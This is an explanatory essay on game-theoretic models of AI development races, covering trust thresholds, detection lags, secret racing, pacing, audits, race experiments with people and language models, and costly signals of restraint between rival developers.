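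Suppose the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09, a probability of about 8%. The firms can stop together while the detection rate is below about 0.43, an average lag of more than 2.3 years. Above that rate, each would rather wait for proof, so neither can rely on the date. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the rate reaches about 1.79, an average lag of less than seven months. Between the two rates, the firms race to ruin in every equilibrium. An inspection scheme that cut the average lag from three years to one would therefore remove these firms' chance of stopping, but one that cut it to three months would make it worthwhile for one of them to stop first.

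In the example, this trap exists only when the probability of a rational rival is between about 7% and 12%. For firms with more trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile before news is fast enough to undermine the common date. The trap can also affect firms that do not deeply distrust each other. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the same formulas put the trap between about 34% and 42%, which is a plausible estimate of a rival.

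The trap also depends on the firms having only trust to hold them to the date. A firm can never gain more than 0.44 by waiting for proof, so a penalty of about five months' profit for missing the date would make every rational firm keep to it, at any detection speed. Someone would have to be able to establish that the firm was still racing and collect the money, and Amodei said this kind of enforcement was hard to arrange.

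*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race to AGI, also finds that better information has mixed effects. Verifying AGI research slows the race during development but makes it less stable in the final "breakout" stage.

### What happens when the numbers change

The thresholds depend heavily on how patient the firms are. A discount rate of 0.1 makes permanent safety worth ten years of current profit, while a rate of 0.3 makes it worth only 3.3 years. At a detection rate of 0.5, moving from the lower discount rate to the higher one raises the threshold for stopping first from 17% to 47% and the threshold for stopping together from 9% to 19%. A company under pressure from investors to show quick returns might well be closer to the higher rate. That rate also meets a condition stated in the July version, that the discount rate must exceed the own gain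 minus the erosion. The July version's own example breaks this condition, since 0.1 is less than 0.25, although the values in the example remain finite.

The firms also know exactly how dangerous the race is. Restoring the discount rate to 0.1 and varying only the hazard gives:

| Hazard per year | Needed to stop first | Needed to stop together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 38% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 27% | 20% |
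| 1 | 17% | 9% |
| 2 | 7% | 2% |

A firm that put the hazard at 0.4 would keep racing even if it were sure its rival would stop. Unlike the model's committed racers, though, it might change its mind if it saw new evidence about the danger.

If nobody knows the hazard, a firm may learn about it by watching its rival. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, and more so when their technologies are alike. But firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments without taking the risk themselves. A firm that is slow for this reason isn't necessarily willing to stop, and may be relying on its rival to keep going. Learning this way is also useful only for accidents that the watching firm would survive.

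### When stopping leaves some of the danger in place

Thresholds as low as 9% depend on the assumption that the danger ends when both firms stop. That assumption fits a disaster that could happen only during development, such as losing control of a new model in training, but not systems that remain dangerous once they exist, for instance because someone might steal them.

Fudenberg and Koh worked out what happens, with instant detection and two rational firms, if the hazard stays at its highest level after everyone stops. A firm then can't escape the danger it has already created, so it weighs its gain from advancing only against the additional danger. It stops when its gain is no greater than

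growth of the hazard / (discount rate + hazard).

In the earlier example, where the hazard grew at a rate of 0.4 a year and the firms stopped after four years, this expression stays below 0.4. The gain from advancing is 0.5, so the last firm running would never stop. A severe hazard that isn't growing can't stop the race either. Making the technology more dangerous at every stage can even prolong the race, because firms that already face a high chance of ruin have less to lose.

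The number of firms racing might also affect the hazard. Suppose the hazard is 0.6 a year while both firms race but 0.4 when only one does. If one firm stops, the other's gain of 0.5 is now greater than the hazard, so it keeps racing. The first firm's restraint would then have reduced the danger without persuading its rival to stop.

### Rivals that don't fit the model

The two firms start level and advance at the same speed, so stopping on the same date leaves neither at a permanent disadvantage. A firm that was behind would be agreeing to stay behind for good, and would probably want more in return than safety from a disaster it thought unlikely. Roussel and colleagues found that a wide enough lead eliminated the trust game.

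A firm with more rivals would need to trust each of them more, because the hazard remains if even one is committed to racing. If a firm had five independent rivals and wanted a 17% chance that all of them were rational, it would need to believe that each had about a 70% chance of being rational. This is a rough guide, since the payoffs would also be different in a race between six firms.

Falling behind is fairly mild in *Racing to Ruin*. The stopped firm's profit shrinks by about a fifth each year while its rival races, and it keeps whatever is left if the rival then stops. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes instead that the winner takes almost the entire prize, and finds that even an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter racing, because its cost appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision whether to wait. Players may deploy early even though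 they expect a net loss from doing so. The main difference between the models seems to be what waiting can achieve. A firm in *Racing to Ruin* has a reason to stop only because its rival may stop in response, and would otherwise race too.

In the model, a rational rival always responds as soon as it hears that the other firm has stopped. Real companies are less dependable because their executives might demand more evidence, disagree among themselves or see a rival's withdrawal as a commercial opportunity. If a rational rival would respond only half the time, the probability needed to justify stopping first in the main example would double to about 35%. But a real committed racer might run out of money or a government might shut it down, so a firm that stopped while the racer continued would still have some chance of safety.

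Finally, firms in the model can never resume after stopping, which is why a stop is such convincing evidence. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the ceiling on the race would no longer hold. Threats to start again might keep both firms racing past it or persuade them to stop well before it.

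## What changes when progress is hidden or only one side slows

Real developers that stop can start again. Fudenberg and Koh allowed for this in a second model, published in September 2026 as *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Its two firms can slow down, pause and resume whenever they like, so each can punish a rival that stops cooperating.

### A safety threshold that keeps rising

At every moment, each firm in the model chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, and it rises at a steady rate that the firms can't change. Capability at or below the threshold is harmless. When the frontier is above it, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits, and pausing doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up. Firms can therefore stay safe without stopping forever if they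 pace, which means advancing along with the threshold.

In the paper's example of a firm considering whether to slow first, the threshold rises at a speed of 0.5. A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 1, and both firms discount future profit at a rate of 3. The unit of time is arbitrary.

If two level firms both race instead of pacing, each goes 0.5 faster. Profits then grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. A firm that speeds up while its rival's speed stays the same gains 0.5 × 2 = 1. Comparing these gains with the hazard of racing gives two cutoffs:

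lower cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × (own gain − erosion)

upper cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × own gain

| Hazard of racing in the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

(The hazard may rise as the firms get further above the threshold. The table uses the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to the firms.)

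Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they would race even if each knew the other's intentions. Everyone else might still want them to slow down, because the firms count only their own profits. Between 0.5 and 1, both prefer pacing together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 1, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows, so endless racing can't be an equilibrium.

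Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because a firm gives up less by pacing. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45 would then rule out racing, whereas at the slower rate it made racing the only outcome. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to full speed.

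### A leader that slows first

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, so both racing and pacing are possible. The leader is exactly on the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it paces while the rival goes at full speed, the rival draws level after 0.2 time units. If the rival then paces too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has lost its lead and goes back to racing as well.

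| What happens | Value to the leader, per unit of its initial profit |
|---|---|
| It races at once | 0.3448 |
| It slows, but the rival never does | 0.3396 |
| It slows, and the rival paces once level | 0.370 |

Against a rival that always races, slowing lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5%, from 0.3448 to 0.3396. Against a rival that will pace, slowing raises it by about 7%, from 0.3448 to 0.370. Fudenberg and Koh report 0.3448 and 0.3396, and 0.370 follows from their formulas.

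The firms in the model know each other's strategies. A leader that didn't know its rival's strategy could use the same values to calculate its trust threshold, which is 0.0052/(0.0052 + 0.0251), or about 17%. A firm in the main example of *Racing to Ruin* needed the same probability to stop first, but the match is a coincidence.

A leader would learn little by watching its rival during the slowdown, because a rival willing to pace would go at full speed until it caught up, just as a committed racer would. If it went slower, the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up and might decide to race after all. The leader can tell which type of rival it faces only once the two are level and its lead is gone.

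Firms can also start restraining themselves too late. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, while profits stay flat and the danger continues. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that two equally advanced firms would pause for at most about 0.12 time units. If safety needed longer than that, they would race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

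Cooperation between firms doesn't always mean safety either. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms can earn more by taking turns racing above the threshold than by pacing if their discount rate is low enough and their gain from progress is large enough. The numbers in the example don't meet these conditions.

### The longest lag that pacing can survive

A developer may have much better models in-house than the ones it sells. To study this, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, rivals can't see the model, and it neither earns money nor creates danger. Each firm paces until it sees that its rival has broken away, then races forever.

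Suppose one firm secretly switches to full speed. Nothing changes until its first secretly developed model comes out, so the comparison can start on that date. If both had kept pacing, each firm's profit would grow at 0.5, and pacing would be worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

At first, the secret racer's profit grows at 1.5, because its own progress adds 2 and its pacing rival's takes away 0.5. With discounting at 3 and a hazard of 0.9, the expected value of its profit shrinks at 3 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 2.4. This lasts for the length of the lag, *L*, until the models that the rival develops in response come out. From then on, profit grows at only 1, and its expected value shrinks at 2.9. Secret racing is therefore worth

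(1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

The longest lag at which pacing survives makes this equal to 0.4. That requires e^(−2.4*L*) = 0.232, so *L* is about 0.61 time units, a little over half the average time to disaster in a race. With that lag, a secret racer would build a lead of about 0.3 that its rival could never close, and would then make about 36% more profit than in a level race.

The limit depends strongly on the hazard:

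| Constant hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The limit also depends on patience. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises it from 0.61 to 1.41 at a hazard of 0.9, because a more patient racer places more value on the safe profits it risks by racing in secret.

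The limit disappears at high risk because racing secretly is then worth no more than pacing, even if the rival never finds out. Undetected racing is worth 1/(1.5 + hazard), while pacing is worth 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, undetected racing is worth 0.417, so only the prospect of discovery deters the firm. At a hazard of 1 the two are worth the same, and above 1 racing is worth less, so the firm has no reason to race ahead of safety and pacing does not depend on detection or punishment.

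In the version of the model with a lag, two level firms will race if each expects the other to, however high the risk. A firm that slowed down alone would lose profit without making anyone safer.

A shorter detection lag can only help in this model, because discovery starts a race and faster detection starts it sooner. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm could go unpunished while it waited for proof that its rival had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

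Hidden models can probably cause harm before a company deploys them. Developers use their best internal models for their own research, where something could go wrong before the public hears of them. A company that raced in secret would then face danger before it had earned anything, which would make cheating less attractive. Its rival would face the same danger without knowing it.

### When one lab slows and the others don't

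Gan's model also shows how much one lab could achieve on its own. In the model, three racing labs get through the transition in 18 months and spend 50% of their computing power on making AI more capable. Under a common rule, they spend 0.06%, which is close to a pause, and take 69 months. They finish at all mainly because their computing power doubles every six months. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

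| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' share in response | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the reduction in risk in the top row comes from the restrained lab slowing down. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen from 75% to about 61%. The rivals' slight slowdown lowers it further, to 57%. They slow because each now has roughly an even chance of dominating the market, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. The restrained lab would finish about four years after them, and by Gan's formulas its chance of winning the market would fall from a third to about 1%.

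Rivals don't always slow down when one lab does. With Gan's numbers, they wouldn't react at all to a very small slowdown. If the market prize were smaller relative to what a lab keeps without winning it, they would speed up.

The two papers disagree about whether one developer's slowing down makes anyone safer while a rival keeps racing. Gan assumes that each lab is responsible for a third of the danger, so a lab that slows removes most of its own share. This assumption suits accidents that could start at any lab. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the frontier matters, so if two firms are tied, one that slows alone doesn't reduce the danger. That fits a danger that only the most capable model poses. A developer that isn't sure which assumption is right should be careful about claiming that its own slowdown protects the public.

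### Audits without a speed limit

In Gan's model, delay is useful because safety research continues in the meantime. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the industry's total hazard, which is about 1.39 over the whole race, by at least 0.083. Discounting contributes 0.0025 to this threshold. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only its own third of the danger. The remaining 0.075 comes from competition, since a month's delay improves the other labs' chances of winning the prize. Under a common rule, no lab gains an advantage over the others, so the threshold is only 0.0025.

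Audits of safety work barely change that hurdle. If auditors made every lab raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most then available, by taking computing power away from customers. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety work and a common limit on research, it would be about 4%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but the labs would speed up and raise it to 66%.

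Gan applies this to the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for voluntary safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. The calculation shows that labs would still have reason to race, although a fall from 75% to 54% would be well worth having. It doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's case for outside evaluators. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so it can't respond to what an audit reveals about a rival. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, and an evaluator helps them by showing each firm how fast the other is going. An audit that checked only safety controls, or whose results stayed private, wouldn't give them that information.

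### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the figures of 18 months, 75% risk and three companies from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The forecasting group offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. It also suggested that regulation could lower the risk to around 40%, and Gan used that estimate to set the assumed effectiveness of safety research.

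Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth in this market. Gan chose the value that makes racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on research. For some inputs, no such value exists. For example, none exists if a full-speed race lasts less than about 13 months, and the labs then race even harder if the reward for a head start stays at its original value. None exists for a full-speed risk below about 11.8% either, because impatience and the labs' disregard for two-thirds of the danger push them past 50% even without a contest.

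The 11.8% limit matters because surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the risk in the model should be higher because the model describes a race at full speed, and also reports results for a 25% risk, which a common rule cuts to about 4%. The direction of the result stays the same, but a reader who puts the risk at 5% can't use the model's figures for one-sided restraint.

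### When one country pauses

One-sided restraint looks more promising when the restrained side is ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on rival countries, models a leader with a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

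The leader could therefore pause for up to a year without trusting its rival. If it continued its safety research, the global risk would fall from 80% to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a year-long pause by both countries. But these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes the transition, for example because it can then protect the world from the other's AI. Without that assumption, even a two-year pause by both leaves the risk at 79%. Once the leader has used up its year, it also can't pause again without trusting its rival, because its lead shrinks while it waits.

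If the follower picked up the leader's methods half as fast, its catch-up time would lengthen to about 15 months. This conflicts with Gan's finding that labs would slow down if they all published their research at once. Openness between domestic labs could shorten the time their government can safely wait for a foreign rival.

A longer pause needs an agreement, and each side may cheat. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds and 1 from an open race, which follows if the other side discovers the advance in time. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. A 32% chance is therefore enough to deter a country with these payoffs, although one that cheated anyway would probably succeed.

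The required inspections become more expensive as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing while both sides wait, so a follower that breaks the pause later catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

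An open race is worth 1, so the countries would stop paying for enough monitoring after month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. The visible gap between them wouldn't have changed by then. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, but if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. The agreement also couldn't start at the original cost if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, because the follower would then catch up in 4.4 months.

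Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides the value of survival or of control. With the much higher risks from the scenario itself, an agreement would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat get ahead than start one, so its threat to respond wouldn't be credible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk also deters the cheat, so threats are unnecessary, but the countries in Gan's model value control enough to take the risk.

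The agreement has a last workable date because it leaves one input to AI progress, computing power, unrestricted. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, that date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a durable halt would cover computing power, algorithms and data, so that progress in one doesn't undo limits on the others. Freezing the supply of chips would stop the catch-up time in Gan's model from shrinking, but a country that secretly found better algorithms could still shorten it.

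## What people and AI models do in race experiments

The race models assume that players work out their best move exactly. Real leaders may not, so a developer that relied on the models could misjudge how its rival would react to danger or to falling behind. Experiments can test some of the models' predictions, though only with small stakes.

### A race with a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online to compete as companies in a technology race. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on how the race went.

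Each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The company that had gone furthest by the end won another 100 points, worth £2. If the two were level, each got 50. After each round, the players saw each other's move, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

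Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the company's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give these average earnings, in points, for companies that never change their move:

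| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

When the maximum is 10%, two companies each do better if both race than if both hold back. When it is 60% or 90%, the table describes an assurance game. The trust threshold is about 68% when the maximum is 60% and 3% when it is 90%, so a player choosing between these two policies should be much more willing to hold back in the 90% version.

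But players could change their moves, and a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that always chooses Safe. Players had an incentive to overtake such a rival even in the 90% version, the most dangerous one. Over nine rounds, one Unsafe move would carry a 10% risk and leave the player with about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout.

### The evolutionary models behind the game

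The design comes from an evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Each developer follows a fixed strategy instead of calculating its best move, and tends to adopt the strategies of developers that earn more. Some developers are always Safe and some always Unsafe, while others start Safe and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers go faster and save the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback. In each round they may also be found out and earn nothing from that round's products.

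When a large prize is close, losing a round's earnings matters little, and the result depends on speed and the risk of a setback. If Unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as Safe ones, developers as a group do better if they are Safe once the risk passes 33%, but Unsafe conduct keeps spreading until the risk passes 78%. When the prize is distant, a high chance of being found out can keep Unsafe conduct rare. Han and colleagues also found cases with a distant prize where more risk-taking would improve welfare, but they measured welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to the public.

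In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues varied which developers competed with each other. Unsafe conduct became much rarer when a few developers had many competitors and most had only a few. The human experiment included neither this kind of network nor the chance of unsafe conduct being discovered.

### How people responded to danger and to each other

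From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% version, 55.8% in the 60% version and 56.4% in the 90% version. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. They added the 10% version after seeing that players weren't behaving as the original model predicted. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices is significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that controls for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

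The similar results at 60% and 90% are hard to reconcile with any theory in which players respond sharply to payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts mostly Unsafe play at 60% and almost none at 90% if developers nearly always copy a strategy that earns more. The model fitted the data best when copying depended only weakly on earnings, so that a developer had about a 52% chance of copying a strategy that earned 10 points more than its own. People may have followed a rough rule instead of calculating the risk, or a £2 prize may not have been worth the effort.

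Players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their moves either. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe. In this game, at least, knowing that a rival generally liked risk would have been little help in predicting whether they would play Unsafe.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player would choose. With the players' positions and their own last moves held constant, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. If players were really responding to their rivals' moves, one developer's visible restraint could make its rival more likely to hold back too. However, the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being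 more prone to race than others, gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent matching may therefore come from pairs that settled early into racing or restraint.

The evidence that falling behind makes people race is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being a step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect is barely significant when the analysis includes the player's first move (p = 0.048) and isn't significant without it (p = 0.113). After rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with leaders slightly more likely to race. These results are hard to interpret partly because Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so people who race habitually tend to be leaders. Fernández Domingos and Han describe their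 findings about rivals' moves and about position as exploratory, because they looked for them after their original hypotheses had failed.

### When the danger falls only on the winner

Even a strong effect of lagging might not carry over to a race that endangers everyone. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without danger. In the 90% version, a company that fell half a step behind an always-Unsafe rival and then matched its moves would collect about 17 points over nine rounds at no risk, while a company that stayed level would average less than 7. Trailing would not protect a company from a disaster that ruined both.

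But shared danger could also make people less careful, since each would bear only part of the harm from their own risk-taking. In Han and colleagues' theoretical model, sharing the setback among competitors left the results unchanged when the prize was close. The experiment can't show whether people would choose Unsafe more or less often than 56% of the time if a setback hit both players.

### Language models in the same race

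In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, and people chose it 56% of the time.

The models also differed in how they responded to danger. This table shows the five models whose rates Pham and colleagues broke down by risk, along with the rates for people from the second round on.

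| Player | Unsafe at 10% | Unsafe at 60% | Unsafe at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also mostly held back at 60%. This pattern earns the most for two identical players who can only race throughout or hold back throughout. The results don't show that the model worked this out, or that it would hold back against a rival less like itself.

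GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but different facts predicted its choices. Pham and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to predict each group's next move. The rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also played in more varied ways. They used all 11 of the common patterns that the researchers identified in the opening rounds, while three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games. A simulation that used one AI model in place of human leaders would therefore leave out much of the variety that makes a rival hard to predict.

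Instructions had a large effect on the models. Pham and colleagues described a company's executive at six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the first level to the last raised the rate of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They separately tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different stories around the game but identical rules. Its rate of Unsafe moves ranged from 0% to about 33%, depending on the story.

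A model may also play plausibly without understanding the race. Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected earnings only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues didn't run this check on the seven models in the main comparison, so we don't know how well those models understood the game. The results show what those models did with particular prompts, and aren't evidence of how an AI company's leaders would behave or how a model would act if it had real control over a company's decisions.

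### Separating fear from greed

A player in the AI-race game may choose Unsafe because it fears that its rival will do the same, or because it hopes to beat a rival that doesn't. Experimenters can separate these motives with games in which players gain nothing by exploiting a peaceful rival, which removes greed as a reason to attack. An assurance game also does this, but in a prisoner's dilemma both motives favour racing.

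*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on written scenarios of both kinds, again with each model playing against itself. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

On average, the models reached the best joint outcome in 47% of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the 317 assurance games. Removing the reward for exploiting a restrained rival, as the assurance games do, seems to have made surprisingly little difference, but the averages combine opposite patterns.

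| Model | Best joint outcome, prisoner's dilemma | Best joint outcome, assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved roughly like a self-interested player who trusts its rival. GPT-5.2 cooperated less often in assurance games, even though it had less to gain there by refusing. Fear of its rival could explain this, but so could a general caution learned in training. Cooperating is riskier than refusing in an assurance game, so a model trained to be cautious may refuse without having formed any view of its rival.

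The models' restraint in the prisoner's dilemmas also depended on the stories used to present them. When Cobben and colleagues gave the models only the payoffs, they chose the self-interested move about 91% of the time. Some models' high rates of restraint may therefore reflect the harms described in the stories more than trust in the other side.

### What a test of distrust would need

None of these experiments tests what happens when a player doubts its rival's type. In the race between human players, both read the same instructions and faced the same payoffs and risks. They were unsure what the other would do, but nobody was assigned to be a committed racer, and players weren't told they might meet one. Fernández Domingos and Han asked players afterwards, in an open question, which move they had expected from their competitor. The answers aren't probabilities stated before each move, so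 they can't show how much trust a player needed before choosing Safe.

Players also saw each move as soon as the round ended, so the race didn't test a detection lag or secret racing. They couldn't stop for good, unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*. The matching of rivals' moves fits the idea that restraint can be mutual, but it doesn't confirm the low trust thresholds in that model.

An experimenter could test the effects of distrust by comparing two groups of players. In the first, 5% of players would have private payoffs that made them committed racers, and the rest would have ordinary payoffs for an assurance game. Everyone would know the percentage but not who the committed racers were. In the second group, everyone would have the ordinary payoffs. Before moving, each player would estimate the chance that their rival would choose Safe. If the ordinary players raced much more often in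 the first group, and gave their rivals much less than a 95% chance of choosing Safe, they would be reacting to one another's distrust as well as to the committed racers, as Baliga and Sjöström predicted. If they raced about as often in both groups, a developer could worry less that a few committed racers would set off a general race.

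## How a rival can show that it is holding back

In the race experiments, players saw each other's moves as soon as a round ended. But a developer that has slowed down can't count on its rivals seeing that it has, and a nervous rival may speed up just in case. The developer therefore needs a way to prove its restraint. Public statements alone can't do this, because a developer racing in secret also wants to appear restrained and can make the same statements.

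### A cost that a racer would refuse

A costly signal is an act that a restrained actor is willing to take and a committed racer would not choose to imitate. A bigger sacrifice is not always more convincing, as can be seen in the payoff example. At *d* = 0.4, a cautious developer gets 3 if its rival distrusts it and both race, and 10 if its rival believes it and both restrain, so its rival's trust is worth 7. A racer that sees no danger gets 5 if both race and 12 if it fools its rival into holding back, so deception is also worth 7. Suppose each could burn money in public to prove its good faith. Both would be willing to burn 4 and neither would burn 8. Because both stand to gain 7, there is no amount that only the cautious developer would burn.

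The bonfire works little better with other racers. A racer that puts the chance of disaster at 10% gains 6.3 by deception (10.8 instead of 4.5). Burning 6.5 would distinguish the cautious developer from this racer, but would use up nearly everything the cautious developer hoped to gain. A racer that accepts a 40% risk because it values sole victory at 20 gains 9 by deception (12 instead of 3), and only the racer would be willing to burn 8.

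The signal has to hurt a racer more than a cautious developer, as inspection does. Suppose either developer loses 1 from inspection, through disruption and lost secrets, and inspection catches a secret race with probability *q*, early enough for the rival to race too. The cautious developer loses 1 and gains 7. The racer loses 1 but gains 7 only if it escapes detection, so its expected net gain is 7(1 − *q*) − 1, which is negative once *q* passes 86%. If each developer lost 3 from inspection, a *q* of just over 57% would deter the racer, and the cautious developer would still have a net gain of 4.

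*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an early application of signalling theory to AI. It describes four kinds of costly signal:

- A sender ties its hands with a commitment that it would pay a price for breaking, such as a public promise to test its models.
- It sinks costs by paying at the start, for example for testing facilities.
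- It pays in instalments if the costs come later, as with continuing verification or accounting for the chips in its data centres.
- Reducible costs are upfront costs that it may recover over time, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Sunk costs resemble the bonfire, and spending that buys nothing fails as a signal for the same reason. But a testing facility has some value to a developer that fears a disaster. If the facility costs 8 and gives the cautious developer extra safety worth 2, its net cost is 6, less than the 7 it stands to gain. A racer that sees no danger would pay the full 8. This only works if the racer has no other use for the facility, and a company may want to test its products for commercial reasons. Tied hands have a different weakness, because a developer that breaks its promise suffers no penalty if nobody finds out. CSET also warned that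 companies may think about these costs differently from governments or from firms in other countries, so a rival may see what the sender considers a large sacrifice as ordinary business.

### Starting with stakes small enough to risk

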